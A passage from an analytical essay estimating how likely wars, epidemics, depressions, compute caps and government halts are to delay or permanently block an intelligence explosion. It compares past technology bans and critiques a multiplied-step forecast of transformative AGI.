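| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9.3 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, upper end | 50-fold | 1.8 years |

The lower end of Ho and colleagues' range, *g* = 1, would mean that algorithms do not improve and the limit holds for good. The two papers also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pretraining methods from before 2024, so they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, so 2.1 is probably too low for someone setting a limit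 today.

### Why a halt might slow algorithmic progress

All these estimates come from years in which developers kept using more computation, and a halt would end that growth. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements reduce the computation needed by a larger factor at larger scales. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that it would need hundreds of times as much at the scale of 2023 models.

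This affects *g* in two ways. Some of the measured progress came from developers moving to larger scales, where methods they already had saved more compute. That source of progress would disappear if the scale stopped growing. Researchers might also miss the next important method, because it might look unimpressive in the small experiments a ban allowed. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

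A halt could also reduce *g* by ending the revenue that pays for research, or by prohibiting the research itself, as MIRI's draft agreement would. But researchers might turn to methods that need fewer chips, and if developers were still allowed to run their existing models, those models could help find such methods.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but this would affect more and more ordinary computing. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. If governments cut it to a third of its previous level each year, it would reach 10^22 after about four years. A single H100 chip could perform a run of that size in less than ten months, so inspectors would have to worry about individual chips as well as data centres.

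Any algorithm must need some minimum amount of computation to produce a dangerous system, and a limit below that minimum would never become too high. Nobody knows what the minimum is, but the human brain gives a rough idea. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. At that rate, the roughly 10^9 seconds that a 30-year-old has lived come to about 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's ceiling. This leaves out everything evolution contributed before birth, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. But the comparison gives no reason to think that today's limits are safely below the minimum.

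A ban can last forever only if its yearly risk of failure falls quickly. Better algorithms raise that risk by weakening compute limits, because more people can then afford to break the ban and inspectors have more places to check.

### What could last for thousands of years

Of the disasters considered earlier, only human extinction would clearly meet the persistence requirement. Repeated collapses of civilisation could block the explosion for longer than a single one. Bostrom argues that their cause would have to be finely balanced, bringing down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw it coming, without ever killing everyone. Each cycle would also give people another chance to escape the pattern. If they had a 5% chance of building superintelligence before each collapse, they would have a 64% chance of doing so within 20 cycles. Bostrom concludes that the pattern is certain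 to end eventually unless the chance of escape shrinks towards zero fast enough, the same condition that applies to bans.

Humanity might also decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom raises three difficulties with this. Enough people would have to want to stop, although technological progress now looks almost unstoppable. The decision would have to apply everywhere, so that no country or underground group could carry on. And later generations would have to keep to it for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom was considering a halt that holds all technology near its present level, which is much harder than forbidding one kind of machine. If only superintelligence were banned, other technology could keep making people richer and healthier, so they would have less reason to overturn the ban. But the same progress would make superintelligence easier to build.

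He thinks a very stable political system with powerful surveillance could preserve the status quo for longer than repeated collapses could. Until now, even the most secure rulers have grown old and died. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that AI could remove this natural limit on entrenched power. Digital minds do not age, and their owners can copy them exactly onto new hardware. The essay imagines asking Madison and Hamilton what they meant by a clause of the US Constitution and treating their answer as final. It says an AI-enforced constitution of this kind "could operate indefinitely". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists the creation of such institutions among the events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects.

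In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution staffed by AI could keep its goals from changing. It could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. It could also check its AI staff against the original record and replace any that had drifted. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. Its yearly risk of failure would then be far lower than that of any human government.

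But this kind of enforcement requires AI that can do the work of human officials, soldiers and engineers. In Chalmers's terms, AI would already exist, and the institution could only block the later steps to AI+ and AI++. It would have to take control before anyone completed those steps, and it could have little time if AI was speeding up its own development. It would also own the chips and AI systems best suited to starting an explosion, so it would have to restrain its own staff as well. Bostrom makes the related point that surveillance and mind control powerful enough to stop progress everywhere might transform human life as much as the technology they were meant to prevent.

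Even a regime that lasts might not keep its ban on superintelligence. Rulers who expected to stay in power for a million years might want superintelligence to help them keep that power, and nobody could stop them from building it. A regime would block the explosion for good only if it could not lift the ban.

### Biological weapons, nuclear tests and human cloning

No ban on a technology has lasted long enough to test these ideas over centuries, but some have lasted for decades.

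The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and is still in force. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it but was secretly violating it from the day it took effect. Around the time it signed, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

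A count based only on whether the treaty was still in force would have shown no failures in those 17 years. For an AI ban, λ has to be the risk that someone resumes the work, not the risk that governments cancel the agreement. The convention has no inspectors, and a ban with inspectors might do better. A secret AI project would need many chips, which are easier to track than laboratory equipment that also makes vaccines. But it might need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, which would leave fewer potential defectors.

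Nuclear testing limits have a mixed record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after preparing in secret, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and none of them has tested a weapon in those places since. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and most of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place after it was signed. France and China did not join, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

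The 1963 treaty was easy to keep because it left the signatories another way to develop weapons. Similarly, a limit on large training runs might last because developers could still look for better algorithms.

In 1996, governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. By then the United States could maintain its weapons with the help of supercomputer simulations, so it needed tests less than before.

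Human cloning is the best example of a lasting taboo. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries have since banned the cloning of people. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty but settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same basic method in 2018. The taboo has held for 29 years. This is limited evidence that it is permanent, since a ban with a 5% chance of failing each year would have a 23% chance of lasting that long.

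There is also little reason to clone anyone. The procedure often fails, it would endanger mother and child, and a country with a few clones would have no advantage over its rivals. When scientists see more to gain, a similar taboo can break. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twins from embryos whose genes he had edited. He said the edits would protect them from HIV. A Chinese court jailed him for three years.

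These cases give a very rough estimate of λ. The 1958 pause, the 1963 treaty among its three original members, the Biological Weapons Convention and the taboo on cloning add up to about 95 years, counting each only until someone first broke it. Two of them failed in that time, a rate of 2% a year. If testing by non-members counts as a failure of the 1963 treaty, China's first test in 1964 makes it three failures in about 33 years, or 9% a year. A ban has an even chance of lasting 34 years if its yearly risk of failure is 2%, and about seven years if the risk is 9%.

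Four cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and people remember these bans partly because they succeeded or failed dramatically. If governments followed MIRI's draft, an AI ban would have inspectors, which suggests a lower rate. But a country or company would gain much more from breaking a ban on superintelligence than from breaking one on cloning, and building superintelligence would get cheaper every year.

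## Combining the estimates into one probability

The obvious way to combine the probabilities of separate obstacles is to multiply the chances of avoiding each one. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used this method in a 2023 contest entry to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

"Transformative AGI" means AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split its arrival into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. The last column shows the running product of these chances.

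| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
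| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

There is a 62% chance that at least one of the five obstacles delays AGI past 2043, since the chance of avoiding all five is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 38%. They lower the running total only from 1.1% to 0.4% because the technical steps have just a 1% chance of success. If that chance were 80%, the same obstacles would lower the estimate by 50 percentage points.

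One of the five, "AI-caused delay", is closer to a motivational defeater. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the term to mean that an expensive but very intelligent AGI might warn people to slow down. Without this step, the chance of derailment falls from 62% to 58%.

These figures look high partly because people tend to treat unlikely disasters as negligible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a once-in-a-century event has roughly a 20% chance of happening in 20 years. The exact figure is 18.2%, and the chance that at least one of three such independent events happens in that time is 45%. Sanders later explained that they considered only the most severe wars, pandemics and depressions, and expected that even many of those would not cause a long enough delay.

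The deadline also matters a great deal. The two gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, about 100 times their figure for 2043. So their 62% is almost entirely a forecast of delay rather than of permanent blocks.

### Objections to multiplying ten steps

Many readers distrusted the method because they suspected it of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits this fallacy by dividing an outcome into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and getting a tiny product because they haven't fully imagined the earlier steps succeeding or have missed other routes to the outcome. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six stages and so put his chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, but Trump won it. One defender of the method answered that a single clear failure is too little evidence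 that multiplying steps works worse than the alternatives.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that ten probabilities multiplied together will almost always give a low number. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover the different routes, and that they adjusted each estimate for the success of earlier steps. For example, they expected factories and power stations to be built much faster in a world on course for AGI than in the world of 2023, and wars and regulation to be more likely.

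Conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed together, but not for steps that can make up for one another. One critic compared the problem to adding five scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five scores are above average is 3%. AI development is partly like this, because very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives the chance that all ten succeed, which may be much lower than the chance of AGI.

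This objection applies mainly to the technical steps. Sanders defined the chance of avoiding derailment as the probability that no event such as a war delays AGI past 2043 in a world that would otherwise have built it by then. Multiplying by a probability defined this way is legitimate. The remaining disagreements are about whether the numbers fit this definition.

Critics gave several reasons to think they don't:

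- If chip production had grown massively, as the fifth step requires, it would probably be less concentrated in Taiwan, and a war there would do less damage. Sanders accepted that 30% might be too high for this reason.
- Heavy regulation would probably slow the technical work as well. A world in which all the technical steps succeed is therefore less likely to have heavy regulation.
- Research and AI progress have not visibly slowed in past financial crises. One critic guessed that one severe depression in ten would derail AGI, not one in two. That would cut the chance of derailment by depression from 5% to 1%.

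Another objection is that the list has only bad surprises. A critic proposed three good ones that might put a late project back on schedule: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive AGI, and a boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The overall estimate becomes

(0.99 × 0.14) + (0.01 × 0.38) = about 14%

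That is more than 30 times the original figure. With a 1% chance for each good surprise, the estimate would still be about 3%. Sanders replied that including such scenarios was reasonable and would raise the estimate a lot. But the critic conceded a weakness in his example. If AGI is very unlikely by 2043, most projects that miss the deadline miss it by decades, so a lucky break would seldom be enough.

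Timing also limits how far forecasters can reuse the estimates for war and regulation. Sanders thought that losing TSMC's factories would delay AGI by a few years. He gave that delay perhaps an even chance of pushing AGI past 2043, because AGI was likely to come late in the period if it came at all. For someone who expects AGI in 2030, a war would have to delay it by more than 13 years to push it past 2043. That forecaster should use a much lower probability than 30%, even if they agree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about how likely the war is.

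### How the technical steps look in 2026

The first three steps, which together give a 3.8% chance by 2043, now look too pessimistic. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 are cautious by current standards, but their answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, times a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it does). Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Neither forecast covers physical jobs, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large is hard to explain by different definitions alone.

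The 16% for running costs depends on how much computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed the brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, but allowed that AGI might need far more or far less. By that measure, all of xAI's Colossus in March 2025 could match two brains at most. By Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, it could match 200,000. A cluster of that size can run a great many copies of a model that writes software well, which suggests that the lower figure is the better guide, at least for writing software.

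Chip production has also grown quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year since mid-2023, it is now about 65 times as large as it was then. Their doubts about physical work have held up better. In 2023 Sanders noted that self-driving cars were taking longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only after many years and billions of dollars of development. Robots still can't do most manual jobs.

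An intelligence explosion doesn't require robots or cheap labour, since a developer could start one with AI researchers that cost far more than $25 an hour. Removing only those two steps raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 4%.

None of the five obstacles has derailed AI development so far. This is weak evidence against the estimates, because even if a 62% risk were spread evenly over 20 years, there would be an 84% chance of no derailment in the first three and a half years.

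### An illustration with three obstacles

Suppose, for illustration, that three obstacles each have a 20% chance of occurring within the window. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. If they always occur together, that chance is only 20%.

Real obstacles are likely to fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an international crisis, and each obstacle has a 65% chance of occurring in a crisis and a 15% chance otherwise. Each obstacle's overall chance is still 20% (0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%).

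Now suppose that each obstacle, once it occurs, has a 10% chance of lasting for good, whatever happens to the others.

| Relation between the obstacles | At least one occurs | All three occur | At least one is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Linked by a possible crisis | 44% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% | 5.4% |

The possible crisis hardly changes the chance that at least one obstacle occurs, but it makes all three nearly four times as likely to occur together. A forecaster concerned about a single delay can mostly ignore links this weak, but one concerned about a disaster from which AI development never recovers needs to account for them.

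The last column barely changes because the example assumes that each obstacle lasts or ends independently. If the three instead lasted or ended together, the bottom figure would be 2%. But obstacles that strike together might be harder to overcome. With a 50% chance that at least one of three simultaneous obstacles became permanent, the figure would be 10%.

### Which links matter

War and chip shortages are the most closely linked. Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 10% chance of happening and would always cause a severe chip shortage, and other causes have a 3% chance of producing one, so the total chance of a shortage is 12.7%. A forecaster who treated war and shortage as independent obstacles, with chances of 10% and 12.7%, would get a 21% chance of at least one, which is too high because the 12.7% already includes the shortages caused by war.

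A war could also speed up some AI development. Armed forces might give AI more money and first claim on any remaining chips, and developers who had resisted military projects might accept them. A war would also make a joint halt by the United States and China much less likely while the fighting lasted. A forecaster should therefore estimate the net delay from a war, including the effect of extra military spending, instead of adding the full delay from lost chips and assuming nothing else changes.

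A chip shortage might make a halt easier to enforce. Inspectors would have fewer new chips to track, and a company that wanted to cheat would struggle to buy any. Over several years, the effect could reverse if the shortage pushed researchers towards methods that need fewer chips. Governments might also see less need for a halt if the shortage had already slowed progress.

When a shortage and a halt stop the same work, any time they overlap counts only once toward the total delay. If a two-year halt falls within a three-year shortage, the total delay is three years. If the halt begins when the shortage ends, the delay is five years.

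Accidents matter mainly because they make government action more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident within five years, and the chance of an American halt is 25% after such an accident and 3% without one. The overall chance of a halt is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 10%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from cases with an accident. Adding accidents as a separate obstacle would therefore count much of the same delay twice, though any pause the developer makes on its own would be additional. If a serious accident happens, the forecaster should raise the chance of a halt to 25%. As the five years pass without one, the estimate for that period should move closer to 3%.

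### The obstacles side by side

Using the figures from earlier sections and assuming the events are independent, the chance that something holds back most leading developers by at least a year within the next five years is very roughly 8% to 17%. The events are a nuclear war stopping the work (0.7%), an epidemic stopping it (0.14%), a depression stopping it (half of 2.5%), a joint halt (1.5%) and a war over Taiwan (5–14%). Without the war over Taiwan, the chance is 3.5%.

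Several of these inputs are illustrations, including the whole figure for the joint halt. The calculation also assumes that any war over Taiwan would destroy the chip factories, which is too pessimistic. It leaves out solar storms and power shortages because there is no good estimate of how often they would cause such a long delay. Spreading the 62% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders evenly over 20 years would give 22% for five years, but their figure also covers milder regulation and shorter delays.

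No similar calculation is possible for a permanent block. The surveys don't show how often a disaster would end in extinction, and the few past bans can't show whether one would last for centuries.

In the table, "no number" means the evidence doesn't support an estimate. Each probability is for the event itself, which often would not stop AI work. The 30-year figures assume constant yearly rates and are especially doubtful for Taiwan and epidemics.

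| Obstacle | Within 5 years | Within 30 years | Reach | Likely delay | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills over 10 million | 0.2–1.2% | 1.5–7% | Depends on who fights | Range only: from little, if it misses the main developers, to centuries | Human extinction |
| Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 1.5–7% | 9–36% | Possibly worldwide | Usually none; no number for the worst cases | Human extinction |
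| Solar storm as strong as the Carrington event | 0.25–5% | 1.5–26% | Power grids in many countries | No number | Nothing likely |
| Severe depression | 2.5%, from a guessed rate | 14%, from a guessed rate | Worldwide | A few years | Nothing likely |
| War over Taiwan | 5–14% | 26–60% | Most developers, Chinese ones less | Months to about 3.5 years | Only escalation to a much larger war |
| Severe power shortage | No number; local shortages exist now | No number | A region or country | Up to several years | A lasting ban or a collapse of industry |
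| Developer's own pause after an accident | Almost certain; several in 2026 | Almost certain | Usually one developer | Days to months | A government that enforces it |
| American halt | No number | No number | American companies | About 4 to 34 months, if superintelligence is one to three years away | Other countries joining and never resuming |
| Joint US–Chinese halt | No number; probably well below 9% | No number; probably well below 41% | Nearly every capable developer | At least as long as it holds; past bans suggest even odds of lasting 7 to 34 years | A yearly risk of failure that falls fast enough |
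| Shrinking population | Almost none | No number; probably low | Worldwide | Centuries, if AI has not arrived first | A population that never grows again |
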